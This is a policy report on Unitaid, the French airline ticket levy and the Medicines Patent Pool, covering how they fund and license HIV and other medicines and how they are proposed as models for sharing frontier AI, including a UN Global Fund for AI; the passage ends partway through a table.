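# The Medicines Patent Pool and Unitaid as models for sharing frontier AI

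## Why Unitaid and the Medicines Patent Pool were created, and who pays for them

Unitaid is a global health agency in Geneva that helps bring new medicines, tests and preventive products to poorer countries, mainly for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Five governments founded it in 2006. Most of its money has come from French solidarity levies, which are small national charges on international activities that raise money for a shared global purpose. The best known is a charge on airline tickets. In 2010 Unitaid set up the Medicines Patent Pool, a separate foundation that persuades drug companies to let other manufacturers make their patented medicines for sale in low- and middle-income countries. Some researchers and UN bodies now cite one or the other as a precedent for widening access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

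Both bodies came out of the AIDS epidemic, and their design follows from the way drug patents worked in it.

### Patents, generics and the price of HIV treatment

When effective drug combinations against HIV were introduced in the 1990s, AIDS deaths in the United States fell by 47% in a year. Deaths kept rising in Africa, Asia and Latin America because the drugs cost too much and were hardly sold there. By one estimate, 12 million people with HIV died in Africa in the decade after the drugs were introduced.

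A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making or selling an invention, usually for about 20 years, and it applies only in the country that granted it. The company that developed a medicine and holds its patents, the originator, can therefore set the price without competitors. Once other firms may make the same medicine, the price usually drops a long way. These firms are generic makers, and ‘t Hoen (2012), in *The Medicines Patent Pool*, described competition among them as the most effective way to lower medicine prices. (Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer, was advising Unitaid on the pool when she wrote this.)

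Many poorer countries granted no patents on medicines until TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property that binds members of the World Trade Organization. India had until 2005 to comply in full. Its drug industry already copied medicines patented elsewhere, and firms such as Cipla made some of the first generic HIV drugs. Prices of the older drugs eventually fell by more than 99%. By 2010, 't Hoen reported, the cheapest standard first treatment cost about $80 a year. But patients whose virus became resistant needed newer drugs, more of which were under patent. Prices were 7 to 17 times higher for a second line of treatment and 13 to 30 times higher for a possible third.

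A manufacturer can legally make another company's patented drug before the patent expires if it has a licence. The patent owner can grant a voluntary licence on agreed terms, often for a royalty, or a government can grant a compulsory licence without the owner's consent. TRIPS allows compulsory licences, and in the 2001 Doha Declaration WTO members affirmed that countries could use the agreement's flexibilities to protect public health.

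Between 2004 and 2008 there were 64 attempts to obtain compulsory licences worldwide. Of these, 53 were for AIDS medicines and 44 were led by governments. More than 80% succeeded, and some of the rest ended in a price cut. Brazil and Thailand also got results just by threatening to issue compulsory licences. In South Africa, AIDS campaigners brought a competition case against drug companies, and the settlement allowed generic production of the main HIV drugs.

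A threat of this kind is credible only if a factory can make the medicine. Most of the factories that could were in India, with others in Brazil, Thailand, South Africa and Uganda. Public money and regulators in several countries helped them grow.

Companies granted voluntary licences largely in response to the threat of compulsory ones. An originator that refused risked losing control of the terms, whereas by licensing a few Indian firms to supply poor countries it could keep the rich markets, where it made its profits. Companies made these deals one at a time at first, and later through the Medicines Patent Pool. Since the peak of the AIDS campaign, governments have sought far fewer compulsory licences, and originators of hepatitis C and tuberculosis drugs have been harder to persuade to license them. This suggests that the threat mattered, but it is only a correlation, and those diseases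 never attracted donor money on the scale of HIV.

Donor money was the last of the four elements, after governments' legal power, generic manufacture and voluntary licences. It came mainly from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the US programme PEPFAR and Unitaid. About $8.1 billion in international funding now supports treatment for more than 30 million people. A decade into the effort, originator companies were still quoting poorer countries $1,033 per patient per year for a first-line treatment. At that price, the drugs alone would cost about $30 billion a year, so donors could not have funded wide access without generics. Donors also created much of the market for generic makers.

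### Unitaid and the airline levy

Presidents Jacques Chirac of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil proposed the airline ticket levy in Paris in September 2005. France began collecting it on 1 July 2006, and Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded Unitaid in September 2006. The World Health Organization hosts the agency. Unitaid pays to get new products developed, tested and onto the market at a low price, while the Global Fund buys in bulk.

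Each government decides whether to join the levy, and those that join tax flights under their own laws. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, listed ten participants as of 2024: France, Cameroon, Chile, Congo, Guinea, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Norway gives part of its carbon dioxide tax instead. EU finance ministers considered a Europe-wide levy early on but rejected it, according to a critical account quoted in Müller's *Climate Solidarity Levies and Alliance*.

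In France, parliament sets the rates in the annual finance law. They started very low. An economy passenger paid €1 within Europe and €4 on a long-haul flight, and a business-class passenger €10 or €40. Parliament raised them steeply from March 2025. The current rates appear in the tax office's guide for airlines, the Guichet fiscal unique des taxes aéroportuaires' *Notice explicative pour l’établissement de la déclaration pour le « tarif de solidarité »* (2026):

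| Final destination | Economy | Business or first class | Private business aircraft (turboprop / jet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, the rest of the EU and European Economic Area, or a country within 1,000 km | €7.40 | €30 | €210 / €420 |
| 1,000 to 5,500 km | €15 | €80 | €675 / €1,015 |
| Over 5,500 km | €40 | €120 | €1,025 / €2,100 |

The tax office measures distance to the main airport of the destination country's capital, so every flight to the same country falls in the same band. Since June 2026, lower rates, starting at €2.63, have applied on some subsidised routes, such as those between Corsica and the mainland.

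The tax applies to passengers boarding in France, regardless of their nationality or the airline's, but exempts those changing planes. The airline owes the tax and normally includes it in the fare. It files an online return every month or quarter, due by the 25th of the following month, and pays the civil aviation authority, which also checks the returns. The tax costs little to collect because airlines already count their passengers. The French government has reported no effect on air traffic or tourism, though that assessment predates the 2025 increase.

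Until 2025 the aviation authority passed the money to the Solidarity Fund for Development, which the French Development Agency managed outside the state budget. At first the levy was close to a dedicated tax for Unitaid. It raised €164.2 million in 2007, and France gave Unitaid €160 million of that, according to a government answer in the French National Assembly.

The French levy raised €373 million in 2023, according to Friends of the Global Fund Europe's *Global Solidarity Levies in Real Life* (2025). Of this, €210 million, the capped amount, went to the solidarity fund, and the other €163 million went to the general budget. Franczak and Abrar wrote that the levy raised about €370 million and that the €210 million went to Unitaid, and Müller gave the same numbers. But Unitaid was only one of the fund's recipients, whose number had grown from three in 2011 to 29 in 2016. The fund also received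 €528 million from a French tax on share purchases, which brought its total to €738 million. Between 2017 and 2024, the Global Fund received 47% of the solidarity fund's money, the Green Climate Fund 20% and Unitaid 12%.

Twelve per cent of €738 million is about €89 million. This is an estimate, because the percentage is an eight-year average, but it is close to other figures. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, once reported a cut in France's yearly payment to Unitaid from €110 million to €85 million, and Friends of the Global Fund Europe asked France to commit €85 million a year for 2026 to 2028. So the amount Unitaid received was probably less than a quarter of what the airline levy raised in 2023.

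The share of Unitaid's own income that came from the levies is also unclear. The text of a report by Friends of the Global Fund Europe gives 47%, but its chart shows $2,849 million from the French levies and $1,403 million from everyone else, which makes the share 67%. The lower figure looks like a mistake from mixing currencies. The text puts France's total contribution at €2 billion, and dividing that by the chart's total of $4,252 million without converting gives 47%. The chart's figure for France looks a little high for €2 billion, but a lower exchange rate would still leave the share above 60%, so Unitaid has depended on France for roughly two-thirds of its money.

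### France takes the money back

That dependence became a problem in 2025. The same finance law that sharply raised the "solidarity" tax on French plane tickets also stopped reserving the revenue for global health. Since 1 March 2025, the money has gone first to France's transport infrastructure agency, up to €271 million for 2026, and then to the general state budget.

In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government explained that the old solidarity fund, an account outside the budget with no legal personality, could not legally continue in its original form. Programme 384, an ordinary budget line with the same name, replaced it. France can still give to Unitaid from that line, but the contribution now competes with domestic spending every year. In the same answer, the government said it expected French payments to both Unitaid and the Global Fund to fall very sharply under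 the draft 2026 budget.

The anti-poverty campaign ONE (2026) reported that France would cut its contribution to the Global Fund by nearly 60%, from €1.596 billion in the previous period to €660 million for 2026 to 2028. The medical charity Médecins sans frontières complained in *Taxes solidaires et lutte contre le VIH*, published on 1 December 2026, that the levies' proceeds still did not serve global health.

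Even the higher rates may not last. In November 2026, French senators proposed amendments to the 2027 budget that would return the ticket tax to its level before 2025, but Parliament had not yet decided (Brémont, 2026, *Taxe sur les billets d'avion, le Sénat veut baisser la taxe*). The amendments Brémont described concern what passengers and airlines pay, and none would restore the tax's link to health.

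The levy proved easy to collect for almost 20 years, but a single finance law undid the promise about where the money would go.

### From a compulsory pool to a voluntary one

A patent pool gathers patent rights from several owners and licenses them from one place. HIV treatment particularly needed one because patients take several drugs together, ideally in a single pill, and different companies often own the patents on those drugs. 't Hoen gave the example of two combinations newly recommended by the World Health Organization. Both contained tenofovir, from Gilead, and lamivudine, from GlaxoSmithKline. One added nevirapine, from Boehringer Ingelheim, and the other added efavirenz, from Merck. Without a pool, a generic maker that wanted to sell both pills might have to negotiate with four companies instead of negotiating once, and a refusal from Gilead or GlaxoSmithKline could block both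 pills.

James Love, an American campaigner on intellectual property, first proposed a pool for medicines at the International AIDS Conference in Barcelona in 2002. He proposed a compulsory pool, modelled on the one the US government organised for aircraft patents in 1917, during the First World War, so that manufacturers could build planes without patent disputes. In 2006 Love's organisation, now Knowledge Ecology International, and Médecins Sans Frontières took the idea to the new agency Unitaid, because a pool would complement Unitaid's other ways of making medicines affordable, such as reliable financing and bulk purchasing. In July 2008 Unitaid's board agreed to work towards a voluntary pool instead.

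The pool cannot make any company sign a licence, and 't Hoen saw this as its central difficulty at the time. She presented the pool as a complement to compulsory licensing, which governments would keep as a separate tool. Any leverage the pool has over a reluctant company comes from outside it.

Unitaid launched the Medicines Patent Pool in July 2010 as an independent foundation in Geneva, with about $4 million to start. The pool describes itself as "United Nations-backed", but it is not a UN agency and is not based on a treaty. It has fewer than 50 staff and its own governing board, in which Unitaid and the World Health Organization participate without voting.

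Unitaid is still the main funder. According to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Unitaid pays for all of the pool's work on HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis and shares the cost of some other work. The French tax on airline tickets has therefore supported the pool indirectly, and a fall in Unitaid's income could reduce the pool's funding too, though Unitaid awarded it a new two-year grant in 2025. Among the other donors, Switzerland funds the work on other essential medicines, and France, Germany, Belgium, Flanders and Japan have supported the transfer of manufacturing technology. In March, a statement from the Medicines Patent Pool (2026) also named as donors Canada and the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which was the pool's first philanthropic donor.

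The pool's mandate has widened along with this list. It covered only HIV until 2015, when it added hepatitis C and tuberculosis. It expanded to patented essential medicines for any disease in 2018 and to COVID-19 treatments in 2020. In 2021 it moved into vaccines and technology transfer, where recipients often need know-how (the unpatented knowledge of how to make a product) as well as a patent licence.

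As of 30 June 2026, the Medicines Patent Pool (2026) had agreements with 23 patent holders. The agreements covered 13 drugs for HIV, three each for hepatitis C and COVID-19, and one each for tuberculosis, cancer, influenza and bleeding after childbirth. They also covered 21 technologies that are not finished medicines, 16 of them for COVID-19.

That count does not include a newer agreement, announced in November 2026 in the Medicines Patent Pool's *MPP, SwiftPharma and CSIR sign technology transfer agreement to advance STI prevention*. Under the agreement, SwiftPharma, a Belgian biotechnology company, would pass its plant-based manufacturing method and know-how to a South African state research council. The council aims to produce an antiviral protein for a vaginal insert being developed to prevent sexually transmitted infections.

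## How the pool's licences work and what they have achieved

The pool's biggest success so far is probably dolutegravir, an HIV drug that suppresses the virus quickly and has fewer side effects than older treatments. US regulators approved it in 2013, and its originator, ViiV Healthcare, an HIV specialist majority-owned by GSK, licensed it to the pool the following spring. By 2023 generic versions had reached 24 million people in 128 low- and middle-income countries, according to an announcement by ViiV and the pool in Pharmaceutical Manufacturer. An estimated 90% or more of people on HIV treatment in those countries were taking dolutegravir.

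### From a priority list to a $40 treatment

Each year the pool lists the medicines it most wants to license. They must be medically important and have years of patent protection left in developing countries, according to *Patent Pooling in Public Health* by Burrone, who worked at the pool. Staff start from the World Health Organization's treatment guidelines but also consider drugs still in trials, so that generic makers can begin work early. Checking the patents was laborious because many national offices had put no records online. The pool later published what it had collected as a free database, MedsPaL.

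The pool then invites the patent holder to negotiate, often without success. Of the products studied in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020), 83 were on the 2010 list, and fewer than 40% of those ever entered the pool.

ViiV signed two agreements, one for adults' medicines and one for children's. The pool makes no medicines, so it invited generic makers to apply for sublicences and looked for firms that could make the drug to a high standard and get it approved. The Indian company Cipla signed in June 2014 and the American company Mylan in July. Eventually 17 companies held sublicences, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Key Features*. ViiV also licensed another Indian firm, Aurobindo, directly.

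A generic maker still has to develop its own version and show regulators that the body absorbs it as it does the original. International buyers also look for prequalification, the World Health Organization's quality check. Cipla and Mylan applied for it in November 2016, and neither shipped any dolutegravir to developing countries before spring 2017. That was three years after the licence, but Burrone put the usual wait for earlier HIV drugs at five to ten years from US approval.

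The price of dolutegravir fell partly because of what buyers did. *Advancing global health access through market shaping* (Wagner, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2017 deal among donors, health agencies and campaigners that capped the price at about $75 per person per year. The US aid agency USAID also promised to buy from two generic makers, so they could start production before individual countries placed orders. By July 2019, nearly 3.9 million people had access to generic dolutegravir. By 2021, more than 22 million were receiving the drug, at under $40 a year.

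Several of these authors work for organisations that took part, including Unitaid, but they were frank about the arrangement's weak points. It depended on donor money, so the fall in price cannot be credited entirely to the licence. Relying on a few manufacturers early on could also have left buyers exposed to shortages or price rises.

### The main clauses

The pool negotiates each licence separately, but most have similar clauses. The licensed territory matters most to patients because it determines where generic makers may sell. After ViiV extended it in 2016, the adult licence covered countries that are home to 94% of adults with HIV in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Medicines Patent Pool. The children's licence reached 99% of children. Coverage is lower when measured by the number of countries. Burrone wrote that the pool's HIV licences included between 55% and 80%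 of middle-income countries, depending on the drug.

Royalties are usually low. Galasso and Schankerman found that more than 60% of the pool's licences charged none, while about 30% paid the originator a royalty, typically 5% of net sales. Under the rest, the pool collected the royalty and passed it to HIV organisations in the country where it was paid. For Tivicay, ViiV charged nothing on children's versions, or on adult sales in the poorest countries and sub-Saharan Africa. In six other countries, including India and Indonesia, it charged a small percentage that depended on national income, as reported in FDAnews' *ViiV Licenses Tivicay to Medicines Patent Pool*.

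An originator may agree to include a richer country in a licence's territory if it earns a royalty on sales there. Some licences include more countries by covering only public health programmes and leaving private sales to the originator.

Generic makers must also meet strict quality standards, normally by obtaining prequalification or approval from a well-regarded regulator. The licences allow them to develop new versions, such as tablets for children, to combine the drug with others, and to challenge the patents they have licensed.

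Licensees may sell outside the territory where doing so infringes no patent. The clause in ViiV's licences, quoted by IP-Watch (2017), specifically includes countries that have issued a compulsory licence. It is meant to ensure that a country left out of the deal is no worse off because of it. But under the pool's licences for COVID-19 pills, a manufacturer that accepted the originator's confidential know-how could sell only inside the territory. About 80% of the firms licensed to make Pfizer's pill accepted the know-how, compared with 18% for Merck's.

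The pool publishes its licences in full, which was unusual in the drug industry. Governments, campaigners and rival manufacturers can therefore check the terms and ask for better ones.

### Why an originator agrees

The originator keeps its most valuable markets, and most countries covered by a licence offer it little profit. Galasso and Schankerman pointed out that in a small market, negotiating and enforcing a contract may cost more than it could earn. The pool takes on much of that work and offers many manufacturers a largely standard agreement.

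Licensing may also improve a company's reputation. Charles Gore, the pool's executive director, said in Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case* that it can raise a company's place in the Access to Medicine Index, which ranks 20 large drug companies. GSK had come top the year before, partly because of ViiV's licences. Gore also contrasted the voluntary pool with the threat of compulsory licensing.

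The pool has since worked with the Boston Consulting Group on *How voluntary licensing advances global health while being economically viable* (2024), which sets out eight ways licensing creates value for companies. The study's stated aim was to demonstrate that value, so it is best read as a sales pitch. The business case is weakest in countries where an originator expects good profits from its own sales, and licences usually exclude those countries.

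### Several patents on one pill

Many people take dolutegravir in a single daily pill with two older drugs, tenofovir and lamivudine. ViiV's licence allowed generic makers to combine dolutegravir with Gilead's tenofovir. Dealing with one pool spares them separate negotiations and can also lower the price.

Suppose a pill needs two patents with different owners, production costs nothing, and buyers want 12 − P pills at price P. Each owner sets its own royalty, and the price is their sum, p₁ + p₂. The first owner earns p₁ × (12 − p₁ − p₂), which is highest when p₁ is half of 12 − p₂. The second owner faces the same choice, so both charge 4. The pill costs 8, buyers take 4 of them, and each owner earns 16.

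That price is too high even for the owners. When one owner raises its royalty, both lose sales, but it considers only its own loss. A pool that set one price to maximise their joint profit would charge 6 and sell 6. The owners would share 36 instead of 32, and buyers would pay less.

The Medicines Patent Pool does not try to maximise profit. *The public health impact of the Medicines Patent Pool* (Billette de Villemeur, Dequiedt and Versaevel, 2026) models it as charging the lowest price that leaves the owners no worse off than if they had licensed separately. In the example, separate licensing earns the owners 32, from 4 sales at a price of 8. The pool earns them the same 32 by charging 4 and selling 8.

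The benefit grows quickly as ownership becomes more fragmented. Applying their formulas to the same demand gives:

| Patent owners | Price if they license separately | Pills sold | Price through a pool seeking access | Pills sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Economists measure the gain to buyers as what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. The pool makes that gain 4 times as large with two owners, 9 times with three, and 25 times with five.

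The model assumes that every patent is essential, that manufacturers compete perfectly and that demand follows a straight line, so the exact multiples should not be taken literally. Pooling changes nothing if one company owns all the patents, as in the table's first row, and many of the pool's medicines have been close to that case. About 40% of the products in Galasso and Schankerman's sample combined several drugs, but often one company owned all the drugs in a combination or the other ingredients were already off patent. Joining the pool did not increase licensing of combinations significantly more than licensing of single drugs.

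Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) described the pool's traditional business as a "clearinghouse" for unrelated licences. They expect true pooling to matter more as the pool moves into biological medicines, which tend to be covered by more patents with more owners. So far, the pool has probably helped patients mainly by letting many manufacturers compete while paying low royalties.

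### What the studies found

Manufacturers with sublicences from the pool had supplied 62.14 billion doses by the end of 2025, according to Versaevel and colleagues. It is harder to say how many would have reached patients anyway, since ViiV had licensed Aurobindo without the pool's help.

In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Wang (2019) tried to isolate the pool's effect using data from more than 100 low- and middle-income countries for 2000 to 2017. The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change after a drug enters the pool and subtracts the change over the same period among drugs or countries outside it.

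The pool raised generics' share of drug supply by 7%, Wang later wrote in The Conversation, apparently meaning percentage points. The increase was larger where the drugs were patented and in countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, where generics had started with a lower share. Companies outside the pool also ran more follow-on trials of combinations containing its drugs, while originators in the pool turned more to new compounds. Wang concluded that the pool had widened access without weakening the incentive to innovate.

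The result on trials needs more caution than the one on supply, because the pool deliberately picks promising drugs, which researchers might have tested more anyway. Wang's purchasing data come largely from internationally funded programmes and end in 2017, the year generic dolutegravir began to ship, so they leave out most of the pool's largest success.

Galasso and Schankerman, economists at the University of Toronto and the London School of Economics, studied whether licences led to sales. They used the same basic method on 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018, with licensing records mostly from the pool. Once a product entered the pool for a given country, the chance that at least one generic maker had a licence there rose from 11% to 84%, but the chance that a licensed maker had launched it there rose only from 7% to 10%.

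A sublicence can cover as many as 131 countries, but a manufacturer will launch only where it expects to make money. Originators also became less active in countries covered by the pool before generic makers were ready to replace them. For the first four years, the chance that anyone had launched the product was about five percentage points lower. Sales volumes rose by roughly 61% from the fifth year.

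The licensing result is fairly convincing. It held when the economists compared the pool's drugs with others it had tried and failed to license, and when they compared countries just above and below the World Bank's upper-middle-income threshold. The launch result is weaker, because the sales data covered only 32 countries and left out sub-Saharan Africa, where need was greatest. Many licences were also too recent for products to have arrived. The effect on launches across all the pool's countries could well be larger than three percentage points, but there is a real gap between permission to supply a drug and actual supply. Galasso and Schankerman reached the same conclusion in the 2024 journal version.

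There is less evidence on patients' health. *TRIPS to Where?*, a review of research on medicine licensing, described only one study of actual treatment rates. In that study, Simmons and colleagues linked voluntary licences for hepatitis C drugs to about 54 more people treated per 1,000 diagnosed. They counted companies' direct licences together with the pool's, so the result does not show what the pool added. The review also gives a modelled estimate that the dolutegravir licence would prevent 151,839 deaths between 2017 and 2032 (range 34,575 to 312,973).

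The largest financial claims come from models that the pool helped to produce. In *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (2017), Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, a team from the pool and Harvard, projected savings of $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on the pool. They multiplied the number of patients who would gain access to generics in newly covered countries by the gap between the originator's price and the generic price. Galasso and Schankerman objected that this kind of calculation assumes an effect in every country covered by the licence, when generic makers launch in only some of them.

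The pool estimates its impact by comparing actual supply with a scenario in which its licences don't exist, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Impact*. Unitaid paid to develop the method, and the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates provided technical help. The pool separates the money buyers actually saved from the larger sum they would have needed to buy the same medicines without it. Its 2026 return-on-investment model is a public spreadsheet that includes the inputs and calculations, so others can vary the assumptions. The most important assumption is what companies would have done without the pool, which nobody can observe.

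### Excluded countries, a secret royalty and lenacapavir

Upper-middle-income countries are the most common gap in the pool's licences, because drug companies see places such as Brazil and China as commercial markets. A country's income classification can greatly affect whether it is included. Among countries within $500 per person of the World Bank threshold, Galasso and Schankerman found that the licences included 56% of the cases just below it and 18% of those just above.

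Burrone replied that the pool can get only what patent holders will agree to, and that its licences still reached further than earlier ones. Higher royalties and deals limited to public programmes had brought in some countries that would otherwise have been left out. The clause on outside sales also lets excluded countries buy generics if no patent blocks them.

The pool may have to accept stricter terms to get a licence that covers more countries. In November 2020, ViiV licensed dolutegravir for Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, all of which it had left out of its earlier deals for the drug. This time it would license only three generic makers, and it insisted on keeping the royalty secret as commercially sensitive. Baker, a policy analyst at the campaign group Health GAP, wrote that the pool had never before removed royalty terms from a published licence. The pool expected a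 price of $400 to $500 a year, when poorer countries could buy the drug for $75 or less.

Baker put the royalty at "orders of magnitude" above the usual 5% to 10%. That is hard to take literally if it is a share of sales, since ten times 10% is the whole price. But outsiders cannot work out how ViiV and the generic makers split the extra cost, which is a good reason to object to the secrecy. Baker expected the pool to answer that it would accept such a term only in commercial markets or where governments agreed, and feared that companies would demand it elsewhere. Azerbaijan and Belarus did receive their first shipments within three months of the deal, according to Citeline's *MPP Celebrates First UMIC Dolutegravir Shipments*.

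Colombia, which ViiV had also left out of its licence, issued a compulsory licence instead. Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues (2026) reported in *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* that the price of dolutegravir fell by about 97%, from 410,000 to 14,000 pesos. Their organisation had defended the licence in court, so they were not neutral, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

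Companies can also bypass the pool and license directly to generic makers, as Gilead did with lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for six months. *The Illustrative Case of Lenacapavir* (Thakur, 2026) reports that nobody who received the drug in one large trial became infected, and that it cut new infections by 96% in another. Merck also bypassed the pool in July 2026, granting seven licences covering 129 countries for alimatravir, a monthly preventive pill still in trials. ViiV, by contrast, used the pool in 2022 for its long-acting preventive drug, cabotegravir.

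Licensing through the pool might not have changed the territory much. The HIV treatment campaign group ITPC complained in *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year* that the Merck, Gilead and ViiV licences left out many of the same countries. The other terms may differ more. The pool's executives told Galasso and Schankerman that many direct licences do not let generic makers sell outside the territory, even where no patent blocks the sale. If the lenacapavir licence has this restriction, a country that followed Colombia's example might have the legal right to buy a generic but struggle to find a manufacturer free to supply it.

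## What has been proposed for AI

Proposals based on these two bodies borrow either the pool's method of licensing or Unitaid's method of raising money. The licensing ideas are still brief suggestions. The fundraising plan is more specific, with a contribution rate, a target and an outline of who would run the fund, but it was still only a plan in late November 2026.

### Resources, access or money

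Both kinds of proposal are forms of AI benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread AI's benefits to countries that would otherwise get less of them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three routes. Countries can receive the resources needed to develop AI, access to existing AI systems, or a share of the money made from AI.

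The resources that could be shared include computing power, data, skilled people and information about how developers train their models. Governments could set up a shared pool of computing power, much as European states pool money for the particle physics laboratory CERN. They could also pay for developers in poorer countries to rent computing power online, and adjust or withdraw that support as needs change. These resources depend on each other, so a country that receives chips may lack the engineers or data to do much with them. The countries that lead in AI also have strategic reasons to keep chips for themselves.

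A version of this idea came up in November 2026 at an AI safety summit in Barbados that the UN co-hosted. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI.

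Sharing access to a model spares recipients the cost of developing their own. One form is hosted access, in which people use a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. Another is an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download for free, though users still need computing power to run it.

Dennis and colleagues suggested subsidies for some users, or lower prices in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Streaming and software companies already vary their prices by country. But people in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and some AI developers were reportedly already losing money. Public subsidies for buyers abroad have been small.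 Between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign purchases of American AI.

Cheap access may not be enough, since about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in a November 2026 brief that models also perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's brief.

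Money is the most flexible thing to share, because recipients can spend it on something other than AI. Companies could donate part of their profits, governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or an international body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs little when a company makes it, which might persuade some to sign, but it becomes expensive once profits pass the threshold. Dennis and colleagues thought companies would be more likely to keep the promise if it were legally binding from the start. They also had modest expectations of governments, because only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

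Their health precedents for an international fund included the Global Fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, a coalition that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Unitaid's levy would also belong on the money route. The Medicines Patent Pool is harder to place because its licences give manufacturers resources (patent rights and sometimes know-how) but are meant to give patients access to a finished product.

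### Licensing proposals

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explicitly used medicine patents as a model in *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a set of recommendations for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. The group credited patent pooling and varied licence terms with bringing life-saving medicines to more people. It argued that intellectual property arrangements could also help countries use AI models, including proprietary ones, while still rewarding the developers.

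Its list of possible mechanisms includes "patent pools to ease access to critical AI techniques". The others are open licences with safeguards, copyright exceptions for research, "sandboxes" for local experiments, and protection for traditional knowledge and cultural assets.

The recommendations do not identify the techniques, the companies that hold the patents, the body that would run the pool or the countries it would serve. The Medicines Patent Pool had to settle all of these points before it could sign a licence, and some are still in dispute after 16 years.

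The same document proposes, more concretely, that India help provide shared datasets, small efficient models and software interfaces as public goods, as it did with its national payments system. India's public supercomputers could become the first hub, offering computing credits, hosting multilingual models and training developers and officials from partner countries.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposed three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defined benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The third pillar has no obvious counterpart in the licensing of HIV drugs, whose purpose was to widen supply.

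The 2026 guidance on AI in health from the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Telecommunication Union cites the Medicines Patent Pool as an example of the licensing mechanisms that WHO and WIPO support. The example is in WIPO's chapter on licensing, *Commercialization pathways*, which describes how patent holders use the pool to allow generic production. The chapter does not propose that the pool license AI or that anyone create an equivalent.

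Its advice to individual developers is more detailed. An AI health product usually combines algorithms, training data, software and a user interface, and a developer can license each on different terms and in different territories. A company might let a partner adapt its diagnostic algorithm to local diseases in poorer countries while keeping rich markets for itself. ViiV licensed dolutegravir on essentially the same basis.

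The main alternative is for the developer to host the product, running the model on central computers, charging poorer health systems less and keeping the model and its training data secret. Clinics need no special hardware, but they do need an internet connection and some assurance that the service will continue. Patients' data may also have to leave the country.

The chapter's case studies suggest that patents may be a fairly small part of what an AI company has to offer. The Indian company Qure.ai makes software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis and other diseases. Its tools are used in more than 90 countries and serve about 15 million patients a year. WIPO attributed the company's position mainly to regulatory approvals, its own imaging data and software built for poorly equipped clinics, rather than to a prominent patent portfolio. The British drug-discovery company BenevolentAI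 patents its methods but keeps its curated data and trained model weights secret, because competitors would find those much harder to copy.

Qure.ai also reached these countries without a pool. It raised about $125 million from investors and received an $8 million grant from the Gates Foundation. It is only one company, and its product has an unusually clear public health use, but its example is some evidence that ordinary commercial licensing and donor support can widen access considerably.

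In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation, whose members grant licences to one another. Such licences generally reduce the risk that one company will sue another, so the foundation is probably closer to the American aircraft pool of 1917 than to the Medicines Patent Pool. A hospital in Malawi gains nothing directly from a licence between IBM and Microsoft, and permission to use an invention does not by itself provide access to model weights or training data.

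### A Global Fund for AI

The UN's plan borrows from Unitaid. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund "capacity-building", meaning the skills, equipment and institutions countries need to use and develop AI. The request, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, was for "innovative voluntary financing options", which excluded a compulsory tax.

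In July 2025, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mainly for countries with very little computing power, data or expertise. Over two to four years, it would help a first group of these countries reach a basic level of skills, computing power, data and usable models. Each country would also need a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

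A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess projects. The fund would be temporary, with goals set in advance and a plan for closing once it had met them.

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the core funding. Guterres also suggested that a group of large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or 10 to 50 cents on a $1,000 sale.

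Such low rates need an enormous volume of transactions. Dividing the target by the rate gives the amount required:

| Amount raised | Transactions needed at 0.05% | Transactions needed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
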